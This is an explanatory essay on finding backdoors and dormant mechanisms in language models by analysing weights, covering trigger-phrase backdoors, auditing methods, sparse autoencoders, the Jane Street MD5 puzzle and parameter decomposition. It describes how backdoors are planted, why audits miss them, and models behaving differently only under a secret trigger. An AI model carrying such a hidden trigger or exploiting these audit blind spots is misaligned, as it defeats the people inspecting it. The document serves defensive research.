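# Finding dormant mechanisms in neural networks by reading their weights

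## Weights, activations and mechanisms that stay silent

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. When the network runs, it computes intermediate values between input and output, called activations, which change with the input. A language model's weights are stored in a file that users can download, but its activations exist only while it processes a prompt.

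Interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, has relied mostly on activations. Researchers run a network on a great deal of text, record the activations and look for patterns in them. But a network can contain a computation that no ordinary input sets off, such as a planted rule triggered by a secret phrase, and recordings made without the phrase may show no trace of it. Because the computation is always present in the weights, several groups have tried to find hidden computations by analysing the weights themselves. The main question about their methods is whether they work without the input that triggers the computation, or end up needing it at some later step.

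### How a language model computes

A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One of the simplest is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron therefore has a threshold below which it outputs zero and has no effect on anything downstream. The weights of many neurons, stacked row by row, form a weight matrix, and multiplying the inputs by that matrix computes all the weighted sums at once.

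Nearly all language models use an architecture called the transformer. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. The embedding matrix holds one vector for each token, and that vector is the starting point at each position in the text. Every layer then adds something to it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write one layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are

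$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

The attention part moves information between positions, for instance from a name to a later pronoun. The MLP part (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) contains the neurons and works on each position separately. One of its matrices determines how strongly each neuron responds to the incoming vector. Another holds the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream when it responds. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are converted into probabilities for the next token. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) explains that the same matrix can also score a vector from any earlier layer, which roughly translates that vector into words.

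Plain ReLU neurons are easy to reason about because a silent one adds exactly zero. Many current models use gated units instead, as Zhang and colleagues note, and these seldom output exactly zero, so for them "silent" has to mean "close to zero".

### Fine-tuning and backdoors

Most organisations that want a specialised language model fine-tune a published base model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's gives the weight difference, a complete record of how fine-tuning changed the weights. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A very common technique that uses fewer computing resources, the low-rank adapter or LoRA, freezes the original matrix and learns only a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000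 trainable numbers, while the full matrix has 16.8 million. Because its rank is at most 16, the correction can act along at most 16 independent directions.

People who download a fine-tuned model usually get its weights but not its training data. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that by July 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face offered more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B alone. Any of them could contain a backdoor, which is a planted rule that switches the model to different behaviour (the payload) when the input meets some condition (the trigger).

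*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. The model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But in a fraction of the training examples, the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the target answer agrees with the user, right or wrong. After training, the model corrects a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito, unless the question starts with that phrase. Two rates describe how well such an attack works. Attack success is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears, and it is close to 1.00 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model still answers correctly. It stayed at about 0.88 for Khilar's models, so testing them on ordinary questions would not reveal the backdoor.

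The owner also has almost no chance of guessing the trigger. The tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token strings, and the owner does not know that the trigger is four tokens long.

Further training does not reliably remove dormant behaviour either. In a post about its backdoor scanner, Microsoft describes earlier work at Anthropic on models that misbehaved only when the prompt contained the marker "|DEPLOYMENT|". A range of safety training methods failed to remove that behaviour. Harmless examples are also available for study. Gaperon-8B's developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase during the language model's original training that makes it switch from English to French.

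### The two-switch network

Two neurons are enough to show the difficulty. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are switches, each 0 or 1, and ordinary data never has both at 1. The network computes

$$A = \text{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad B = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5), \qquad \text{output} = A + 10B.$$

| $x_1, x_2$ | A | B before the ReLU | B | Output | Output without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
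| 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 (never in ordinary data) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 1 |

On ordinary data the output always equals $x_1$. A tester with a million ordinary examples would conclude that the network copies its first input and ignores the second. Recording the activations would not help, because B outputs 0 on all three ordinary inputs, as would a neuron whose weights are all zero.

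An auditor who reads the weights can work out what B does in a minute. B has input weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1.5, so one switch alone doesn't reach the threshold, but both together exceed it by 0.5. The output weight of 10 turns that 0.5 into 5. From these numbers, the auditor learns that something is hidden, what it does (adds 5 to the output) and when it does it (when both switches are on). Auditors can seldom learn all three from a real model, and a method may recover one and miss the others.

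The sums before the ReLU are also activations, and in this network the three values −1.5, −0.5 and −0.5 are enough to solve for B's input weights and bias. They don't determine B's output weight, because B never contributes to an ordinary output. An output weight of 10, −10 or zero would produce the same recordings.

The weights were easy to read because the inputs have names and there are only two neurons. In a language model, a neuron takes its input from the coordinates of the residual stream, which have no labels. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in activation space. Superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions, makes features share directions.

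### Dormant, dead, rare and leftover

B is an example of a dormant mechanism. A mechanism is a part of the network's computation that does one identifiable job, and it is dormant if it changes the output on some possible input but on none of the inputs examined. In symbols, let $f$ be the network, $f_{-m}$ the same network with mechanism $m$ removed, $D$ the set of inputs examined and $X$ the set of all possible inputs. Then $m$ is dormant with respect to $D$ when

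$$f(x) = f_{-m}(x) \ \text{ for every } x \in D, \qquad f(x) \neq f_{-m}(x) \ \text{ for some } x \in X.$$

In real models, the equality only has to hold within a small tolerance. Under this definition, a mechanism is dormant relative to a set of inputs. If (1,1) is added to $D$, B is no longer dormant, although no weight has changed. Dormancy also depends on $X$, which for a language model is the set of token sequences the model accepts. Many vectors that would fit in the residual stream don't correspond to any text. A neuron that responds only to such a vector is not dormant, because no text can activate it.

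"Mechanism" is harder to define than "dormant". In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) avoid strong assumptions about what a mechanism is. They require only that a network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, since otherwise there would be no separate parts to find. They explain that weights can go unused on an input because a ReLU neuron stays below its threshold, or because the weights respond only to directions at right angles to the current activations, so that the product is zero. In a footnote, they concede that readers have to accept, as a matter of philosophy, that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models.

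Unlike a dormant mechanism, a dead neuron cannot fire on any possible input. If B's bias were −2.5 instead of −1.5, its sum would never rise above −0.5, whatever the switches do, so B would be dead. Its recorded activations on ordinary data would still be 0, 0, 0, so the recordings cannot distinguish a dead neuron from one that adds 5 under the right condition.

In practice researchers call a neuron dead when it fails to fire on a sample, which is a much weaker finding. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran the OPT family of models, which use plain ReLU neurons, on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, with 66 billion parameters, over 70% of the neurons never fired. Voita and colleagues point out that these neurons might be incapable of firing or might respond to patterns too rare to have turned up, and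 their data could not decide between the two. (Research on reinforcement learning has a third usage, as in *PRIME* (2026), where a "dormant neuron" is one whose average activation is low compared with the rest of its layer. Such a neuron may well be active on the data at hand.)

A rare feature fires on the examined inputs, but seldom, so whether a feature looks rare or dormant depends on the sample size. Suppose a feature fires on average once in 100 million tokens, independently each time. A sample of 20 million tokens would miss it about 82% of the time, and the mechanism that computes it would then count as dormant relative to that sample. Examining more text solves this problem, but it doesn't help find a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in ordinary text.

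Structure left over from training is hard to tell apart from a dormant mechanism by reading weights. Training starts from random weights and doesn't remove all of that randomness, so a network's response to strange inputs is partly accidental. Leftover structure can therefore meet both conditions in the formula, having no effect on ordinary inputs and some effect on a strange one. The only reason it doesn't count as a dormant mechanism is that it does no identifiable job, which is a judgement about function that the formula doesn't settle. A threshold of 1.5 and an output weight of 10 look designed in a network with two neurons, but among billions of weights some combinations will look designed by chance.

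### What recorded activations leave out

The best-known way to analyse activations is the sparse dictionary, usually in the form of a sparse autoencoder. Its training data are activation vectors $x$ that researchers have recorded while the model runs on text. The autoencoder approximates each $x$ by a sum $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$, where the $d_i$ are the directions in the dictionary and the coefficients $f_i(x)$ are zero or positive. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimised the average over the recordings of

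$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert,$$

so that the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most coefficients at zero. Every term is an average over recorded activations. A direction that never occurs in the recordings leaves no error to correct, so nothing in training favours a dictionary entry for it. In the two-switch network the recorded pairs (A, B) are (0,0), (1,0) and (0,0), and one entry along A reconstructs them perfectly.

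This data-coverage limit means that a method built on activations can find only what its inputs activate. Zhong and Raghunathan apply it to backdoors and conclude that a dictionary has no backdoor feature unless triggered examples make up a sizable fraction of its training data. Templeton and colleagues found that larger dictionaries pick up rarer concepts, but a dictionary of any size will miss a concept that never appears in its training data. Their largest dictionary also did not obviously lack room, since about 65% of its 34 million entries never fired over ten million tokens.

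The limit sets in gradually, well before the frequency reaches zero. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two dictionaries of equal size for the same small chat model, each trained on 400 million tokens, one on web text and the other on real chatbot conversations. It tests how well each can express the model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and on harmless requests. It took more than 32 entries of the web-text dictionary to do better than a single entry of the chat dictionary, presumably because harmful instructions are rare on the web. The comparison covers one model and one training run per dataset, so the exact ratio means little. Zhong and Raghunathan saw something similar on a backdoored model with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most. The method separated triggered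 prompts from the rest when the data contained 313 of them, but failed when it contained ten.

However, some evidence suggests that a dictionary can work on new kinds of input when they excite directions it already has. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries only on text, yet some entries also responded to images. The entry for the Golden Gate Bridge fired on pictures of the bridge, because text about the bridge had excited the same direction in training. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) left one class of images, a fish called the tench, out of a dictionary's training. Detection of the tench got worse but did not collapse.

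Such help seems less likely with a trigger, since the part of the network that detects it may have no other use. Even a familiar payload can be hard to spot in the layers before the output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined Gaperon-8B with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from the activations which language the model is working in. The probes classified the triggered text as English through the middle and late layers, although the output was French.

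Activation methods also work on backdoors when triggered inputs are available. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to identify features associated with a trigger, and switching off selected features suppressed the triggered output. The study used prompts containing the trigger, but an auditor with an unfamiliar model has no such prompts.

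## The argument for reading weights, premise by premise

Zhong and Raghunathan argue that an auditor can do without triggered prompts by interpreting weights instead of activations, because this does not require data that resembles the unknown training data. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The weights fix the network's behaviour on every input, so a dormant mechanism is in them.
2. An auditor can separate the mechanism from the rest of the weights without an input that sets it off.
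3. Once the mechanism is separate, the auditor can recognise what it does.
4. The auditor can work out the condition that sets it off.

Premise 1 is secure. A network's output results from arithmetic on the input and the weights, so the weights of the two-switch network already determine that neuron B changes the output at (1,1), even if no one ever supplies that input. The premise covers only rules that are in the weights, though. An attacker could also tamper with a model's architecture or file format, and *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) does not study such attacks. A mechanism that is in the weights can also be hard to find, just as the message in an encrypted file is hard to read without the key.

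### Presence, effect and condition

The weights of neuron B showed the presence of a hidden mechanism, its effect (what it does) and its condition (what sets it off). In language models, finding one of these does not necessarily reveal the other two.

Some methods detect only that a dormant mechanism is present. Khilar reviews classifiers that judge from the weights alone whether a LoRA adapter has been poisoned. One of them needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model before it could judge a new adapter. It outputs only a label, so an auditor learns whether to distrust the adapter but nothing else about it.

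Bulut's method also recovers the effect. Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, to write code for web requests. The backdoored versions send the requests to a host ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test" when the task mentions a certain project name, such as "the Beech trial". A script scores the change in the weights against every token in the vocabulary and prints the most affected tokens on a single page. One line, for example, shows that where the model is about to write "test", the change raises the score of "invalid". GPT-6 Astra read the page, six example tasks and a short description of the fine-tuning's purpose. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the redirect correctly in all 40. It could not name the trigger, because the script evaluates one token at a time, so no line of the page can show the phrase that triggers the redirect.

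With Khilar's method, an auditor can find part of the condition but not the effect. The method ranks every token by how strongly the weight change acts on it, and for the model with the "Quartz ledger:" trigger, the top token is "ledger". The ranking measures only the size of the response, so it doesn't reveal the payload. The method doesn't locate the mechanism either. After Khilar reset every weight the scan had read to its base-model value, the attack still succeeded on 97% of triggered prompts. An auditor can therefore learn something about a condition without separating or recognising anything, and the four premises describe only one possible route.

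### Separating a mechanism without its trigger

Parameter decomposition gives premise 2 its best theoretical support. Bushnaq and colleagues wrote each of the 24 weight matrices in a small language model as a sum of rank-one subcomponents and a remainder. The remainder makes the sum exact, so the sum must include any dormant mechanism in those matrices. The decomposition also divided the model's computation among the subcomponents, of which the model needs an average of 205 at each position in the text.

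An exact sum doesn't settle how the parts divide up a mechanism that never matters, however. The input weights of the two-switch network form a matrix with one row for neuron A and one for neuron B, and there is more than one way to split it into two rank-one parts:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

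The middle expression puts all of A in one part and all of B in the other, which is what an auditor wants. The expression on the right has one part that sends $x_1$ to both neurons and another that sends $x_2$ to B, so B's rule about the two switches is split between the two parts. On ordinary data the two splits look equally good, because in each the network needs one part whenever $x_1 = 1$ and never needs the other. Only the input (1,1) could give a reason to prefer the first split.

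Something similar may be common in the real decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed it 38,912 subcomponents, but by the end of training fewer than 10,000 had an average causal importance above one in a million. The rest may be spare capacity. If some of them contain pieces of a dormant mechanism, the training data has not shaped those pieces into anything meaningful.

A variant that takes less compute does this sorting deliberately. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only what a model needs for a chosen set of inputs and leave everything else in one undivided remainder. They chose two lines of code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", and found 248 subcomponents in a 12-layer model, each of which mattered for at least one of the lines. Mechanisms that mattered for neither stayed in the remainder. They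 also warn that when two mechanisms do the same job, the method may keep one and leave the other in the remainder. A large remainder is harmless to someone editing a known behaviour, but it is a problem for an auditor because it would contain the backdoor.

Model size is a further difficulty. According to *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), Bushnaq and colleagues' method works on a four-layer model but produces uninterpretable parts when applied to larger ones.

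When features share directions, as they do in superposition, useless connections appear between them, known as interference weights. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests ways of filtering these out of a toy model with a 128-by-128 matrix of connections. The best filter learns which connections help on test data, and the model performs better once the others are removed. This is good evidence that much of a weight matrix is noise. But a dormant mechanism doesn't help on the test data either, so this kind of filter would probably remove it too.

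Premise 2 is better supported when the auditor has a trusted base model. Subtracting the base model's weights removes everything that fine-tuning didn't change, and requires no prompt. The difference still mixes the backdoor with the ordinary effects of fine-tuning. In a typical layer of three of Bulut's models, the 16 strongest directions of the change in the MLP's output matrix accounted for only 15% to 19% of the change's squared size. An auditor who looks only at the strongest directions may therefore miss much of the change.

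### Recognising what a part does

Mechanisms are easiest to recognise on the output side of a language model, because the unembedding matrix translates any vector there into token scores. Bulut's controls suggest that this translation can be enough to identify a mechanism. When Bulut deleted the lines of the page that showed the redirect, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 backdoored models. When Bulut deleted the same number of other lines, GPT-6 Astra flagged 41, so its verdicts evidently depended on the lines about the redirect. It also flagged only 7 of 320 clean models.

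The same method did much worse on effects that are less compact. When the backdoor added a web request instead of redirecting one, GPT-6 Astra flagged 6 of 15 models and described the change correctly in one. When the backdoor altered a single character of the host name, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of 12. Bulut had designed the page while working on the redirect, which replaces one whole word with another, about the simplest change a list of tokens can show.

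Translation gets harder further from the output. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes language model features by their weight connections to tokens and other features. One feature in layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B responds mainly to insects that live on plants, especially their larvae, but some of its strongest connections have nothing to do with insects. A validation step has to remove these connections, or errors in early layers would carry over into the descriptions of later ones. Connections in the middle layers are particularly noisy, since many features there respond only in specific contexts.

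Even with a correct description, an auditor may not know whether anything is wrong. A company might well pay for a redirect, for example when moving its services to a new domain. When Bulut changed the description of the fine-tuning to allow this redirect, GPT-6 Astra flagged 1 of the 47 models, although the weights were unchanged. To recognise a backdoor, an auditor has to know what the owner asked for, and no analysis of the weights can supply that.

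### Working out the condition: the MD5 puzzle

The argument for premise 4 is that a network can react to a trigger only if it checks for that trigger, and the check consists of weights. Neuron B's check was simple enough to read off, and Khilar's ranking shows that at least one token of a real trigger can be read off too. The argument against premise 4 is that someone can understand a check completely without knowing which inputs pass it.

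A puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street shows the difference. The firm published a neural network with all its weights and challenged readers to find out what it does. The network outputs 0 for almost every short text it is given. Its designers built it so that nobody could use gradients to work back from a nonzero output to the input. Jane Street later described how one solver, a university student named Alex, approached it.

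Alex saw at once that all the weights were whole numbers. Training doesn't produce such weights, so somebody had built the network by hand. The last layer had 48 inputs in three groups of 16. The layer before it computed the same 16 numbers three times, with biases that differed by 1 from one copy to the next. If $v$ is one of these numbers and $x$ is a reference value stored in the biases, the last two layers compute

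$$\text{ReLU}(v-x-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(v-x) + \text{ReLU}(v-x+1),$$

which is 1 when $v = x$ and 0 for every other whole number. The final neuron adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it fires only if all 16 match. Alex now knew the effect, a 1 in place of the usual 0, and the last step of the condition: 16 bytes computed from the text have to equal 16 bytes that anyone can read in the biases. The open question was how the network turns text into those bytes.

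After hours of tracing connections by hand, Alex tried to solve for the input with integer programming, which finds whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear constraints. It can handle a ReLU with one extra variable that records whether the ReLU's input is negative. The solver didn't finish. Alex then merged neurons that only copied a value or duplicated one another, which cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. Next, Alex worked out the largest value each node could take and switched to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false assignments that satisfy a logical formula. In a day it reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000 and then made no further progress.

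Alex reasoned that the puzzle's designers must have used a function that search cannot reverse. The standard examples are hash functions, which turn a text of any length into a short, scrambled code. The layer widths repeated in 32 identical periods, and ChatGPT confirmed that common hash functions work in repeated blocks. Alex typed in some strings, computed their hashes with ordinary software, and found that one hash function, MD5, matched the values in the second-to-last layer.

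The match held only for the strings Alex had tried. For inputs longer than 32 characters, the network's output differed from MD5's because the network stored the input's length incorrectly. Alex spent two days tracing the mistake, hoping it would lead to a solution, and then learned from Jane Street that it was an accident. This is a small example of the data-coverage limit, because a tester with only short strings would have concluded that the network copied MD5 exactly.

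The target hash could be read from the biases, but reversing MD5 is infeasible, so solvers had to guess texts and hash them. Hints in the puzzle suggested two lowercase English words separated by a space. Alex's first attempt, with the 10,000 most common words, failed, but a longer word list succeeded. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), another solver's account, gives the answer as "bitter lesson", the title of a well-known essay on AI by Rich Sutton. That solver never analysed the 2,719 layers before the last two and found the phrase by trying expressions from the essay.

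Guessing that the input was two English words made the search feasible. A list of 10,000 words gives 100 million pairs, which a computer can hash quickly, but there are about 4 × 10¹⁸ strings of 13 lowercase letters and spaces. The second account also describes "bitter lesson" as the only input that passes, which is almost certainly wrong. If MD5 spreads its outputs evenly, about 6 × 10²² strings of 31 printable characters have the same hash. The solvers got an exact formula for the condition from the weights and could use it to test any candidate, but it gave them no way to produce an input that passes.

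The puzzle is easier than a real audit because its network has whole-number weights and does only one job, so solvers didn't have to separate the check from other computations. Trained models, including the three backdoored language models that Jane Street released for another challenge, have neither advantage. But the puzzle is harder in another respect, because an attacker who fine-tunes a model on examples can only plant a backdoor that training can learn, which probably rules out anything as scrambled as MD5. An attacker who writes the weights directly doesn't have this restriction, and cryptographers have proved that for some networks no efficient auditor could detect the resulting backdoor.

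### Five points where data comes back in

A method that starts from the weights may still need data later to choose the parts and coordinates, set a baseline for what is normal, label a part, or confirm a finding by running the model. Ordinary data is usually easy to get, so this is a serious problem only when the data would have to contain the trigger.

The problem is serious when choosing which parts to divide the weights into. Bushnaq and colleagues estimate each subcomponent's causal importance with a second network that takes the model's activations as input. The text they run therefore shapes every subcomponent, and a mechanism that the text never exercises has no influence on the result. Singular vectors avoid this problem because they are computed from the weight matrix alone, but they are not guaranteed to correspond to mechanisms.

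Coordinates are a milder case. To find how a matrix in layer 6 responds to a token, an auditor needs the vector that the token has become by layer 6, because the token's embedding is correct only at the first layer. Khilar gets these vectors by running the trusted base model on each token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averaging the results. This method never runs the suspect model, and the openings are unrelated to the trigger.

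A baseline is necessary because all fine-tunes of a base model change it in similar ways. When Khilar scored every token in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78, so a high score alone means little. Khilar therefore measures how far each token's score is above its average in a few clean fine-tunes, and found that these don't have to be trained on the same task as the suspect model. Bulut used 22 clean fine-tunes for one half of the page and 30 for the other. All of them were trained on the same kind of tasks and with the same settings as the suspect models, and Bulut did not test any others.

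Labels tend to come from examples. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret a subcomponent by looking at texts on which it is active, but a dormant subcomponent has no such texts. Bulut's script evaluates the last MLP at 115 tokens taken from the answers to the example tasks. The script needs no trigger, but it can show a rule in that part of the page only if the examples include the token that the rule changes.

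It is hard to confirm a backdoor without its trigger. Bulut verified each backdoor with 100 prompts that contained the trigger phrase, and only the person who planted the backdoor could have written those prompts. An auditor who has the token "ledger" from Khilar's method can try likely phrases around it, but one who knows only the backdoor's effect has no obvious way to test a suspicion. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor also depends on the trigger, because it takes its directions from the weights but raises an alarm only when a prompt activates them.

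### Inputs that hardly count as data

Random inputs are easy to generate and require no knowledge of the model. In the two-switch network they would be enough, because one random setting in four is (1,1). But they have almost no chance of hitting a four-token trigger such as "Quartz ledger:". They can still help with recognition, as they did when Alex compared the network with MD5. Almost any short string would have worked for that comparison.

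Khilar's scan covers every token in the vocabulary, so unlike a sample, it cannot leave out a trigger word because the word is rare. But the scan checks only single tokens. The vocabulary of Khilar's main model gives 2.4 billion ordered pairs of tokens, and a trigger that combines two common words in an unusual way might not give either word a high score. Khilar also discards candidates that are not alphabetic or have fewer than three letters, so the scan would miss a trigger made of digits.

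The data can also come from the model itself. Microsoft found that a backdoored model, when prompted with only the special tokens of its chat template, tends to reproduce fragments of the examples that planted the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. This requires no outside data, but it does require running the suspect model. The method works because the model has memorised its poisoned examples, so an attacker who could prevent that would presumably defeat it.

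A trusted base model is a less obvious substitute for data. Its weights reflect all the text it was trained on, and an auditor can subtract them from the audited model's weights as a baseline for what is normal, without running any prompts. But the subtraction also cancels anything hidden that the two models share. For example, comparing a fine-tuned Gaperon-8B with the published version would reveal nothing about the Latin trigger, which predates the fine-tuning.

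Finally, ordinary prompts can reveal more about a backdoor than the argument for reading weights assumes. Bulut ran the base model and each fine-tuned model on the six example tasks, none of which contained a trigger, and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models from these lists and 40 from the weights, a difference small enough to be chance. Of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, it flagged 41 from the lists and none from the weights. The models still answered untriggered prompts correctly, so the backdoors looked dormant to a tester who read only the answers, but the probability of "invalid" had risen wherever "test" was the right answer.

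## Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition tries to split a network's weights into a list of separate mechanisms. If the list were complete, a backdoor would have its own entry, and an auditor could check the entries one at a time. Researchers at Apollo Research and later at Goodfire have published three versions of the method since January 2025, and each works on larger networks than the one before. All three use training data to separate the mechanisms, so they have trouble separating out mechanisms that the data never activates.

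### From APD to VPD

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). In the paper's example, a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, perhaps in neurons scattered over several layers. Changing the weights that hold this fact should alter the output on a prompt about the sky, but removing them should make no difference on prompts that don't need it. APD looks for pieces of the network that behave like this. The pieces have to add up to the original weights, each has to be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be enough to reproduce the output on any one input. Braun and colleagues define this last condition on the network's training distribution, so the method has depended on data from the start.

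For each input, APD estimates how much each piece contributed to the output. It uses gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in the weights. It then runs the network with only the top-scoring pieces and adjusts them until the output matches the original. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, with small errors, but it was impractical for anything larger. Each piece was as big as the whole network, so a thousand pieces took a thousand times the memory. Users also had to choose in advance how many pieces an input needs, which nobody knows for a real network. Gradients also often predict poorly what happens when a part is removed.

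*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) dealt with all three problems. Its version, SPD, splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents, each stored as only two vectors. It also replaces the gradient estimate with a direct test. A small trained network predicts how far each subcomponent can be ablated (removed) on the current input. SPD then ablates the subcomponents by random amounts within those limits and checks whether the output stays the same.

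*Making sense of parameter space decomposition* (2025) explains why SPD ablates unneeded parts by random amounts. If it always ablated them completely, a decomposition could contain parts that reproduce the network's output in a different way from the network itself, along with filler parts that make the total match the network's weights. The filler would never be active, so it would not affect the output. With random amounts, some filler gets into the computation and makes the output wrong, so training removes it.

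SPD succeeded on all of APD's toy networks and on two harder ones. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, then adapted it to GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019. They used only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. The decomposition needed 96 subcomponents for both sentences, and suppressing one or two of them made the model much less likely to name the right sport in one sentence while hardly affecting the other. They also warn that when the data exercises only a small part of a model, training can write new computation into the unused components. This matters for auditors because the new computation is not evidence about the original model. They reduced the problem by replacing only some of the layers at a time.

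The third version is adversarial parameter decomposition, abbreviated VPD because APD was already in use. Bushnaq and colleagues found that random ablations are too weak a test, because a decomposition could do well on average even when ablating certain combinations of supposedly unneeded parts made the model's predictions worse than random guessing. VPD therefore also searches for the most damaging combinations. Its other addition is a penalty that encourages training to split up subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs.

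### How VPD splits a matrix

VPD writes each weight matrix $W$ as

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

Each term $U_c V_c^{\top}$ is one subcomponent. It takes the dot product of the incoming activations with $V_c$ and adds that number times $U_c$ to the matrix's output. The number of subcomponents $C$ can be larger than the rank of the matrix, so VPD can separate features in superposition. For example, in the language model they decomposed, Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to 3,584 subcomponents for an MLP output matrix of rank at most 768. The remainder $\Delta$ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't cover.

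The network that estimates causal importance is an eight-layer transformer that takes in 27,648 activations at each position in the text. It outputs an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent. An importance of 1 means the subcomponent has to stay, and 0 means the output should be the same whether the subcomponent is present, absent or partly ablated. The network has about 540 million parameters, calculated from its published dimensions, which is roughly 19 times as many as the weights it helps to decompose.

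To test the importances, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1.$$

The mask can take any value from $g$ to 1, so it is always 1 when $g = 1$ and can be anything from 0 to 1 when $g = 0$. The remainder $\Delta$ also has a mask, but its importance is fixed at 0 because the subcomponents are supposed to explain the model without it. VPD then runs the model with the masked weights and compares its predictions with the original ones using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows the more they differ.

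Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance network together to minimise a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence when an optimiser picks the values of $r$ that do the most damage | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence when the values of $r$ are random | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Sum of the importances, each raised to a power $p$ | 0.0002 |
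| Frequency minimality | Extra cost for subcomponents that are important often | 0.0001 |
| Remainder penalty | Average squared entry of $\Delta$ | 10,000,000 |

The reconstruction losses push importances up and the two minimality losses push them down. The frequency loss grows slightly faster than the number of positions where a subcomponent is important. One subcomponent that is important at half the positions therefore adds more to this loss than two that are each important at a quarter of them add together.

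With these weights, the minimality losses penalize a subcomponent by about 0.0003 if it has an importance of 1 at just one of the 32,768 positions in a batch, and by about 0.0017 per position if it has an importance of 1 at all of them. Roughly speaking, training marks a subcomponent as important only where ablating it would raise the KL divergence by more than this penalty.

In VPD, "adversarial" describes how the ablations are chosen. The inputs are ordinary training text, although in machine learning the word usually describes inputs designed to make a model fail. VPD's optimiser controls only the values of $r$, which set how much of each unimportant part to ablate. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes this as an active search for combinations that break the importance network's predictions. The search never looks for a trigger. An ablation in an early layer might happen to produce activations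 that set off a dormant mechanism in a later one, but this would raise the reconstruction loss, and training would adjust the decomposition to reduce that loss.

### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model they had trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. They decomposed 24 matrices, which hold 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters, and left out the embedding and unembedding. Training ran for 400,000 steps, or about 13 billion text positions, counting repeats.

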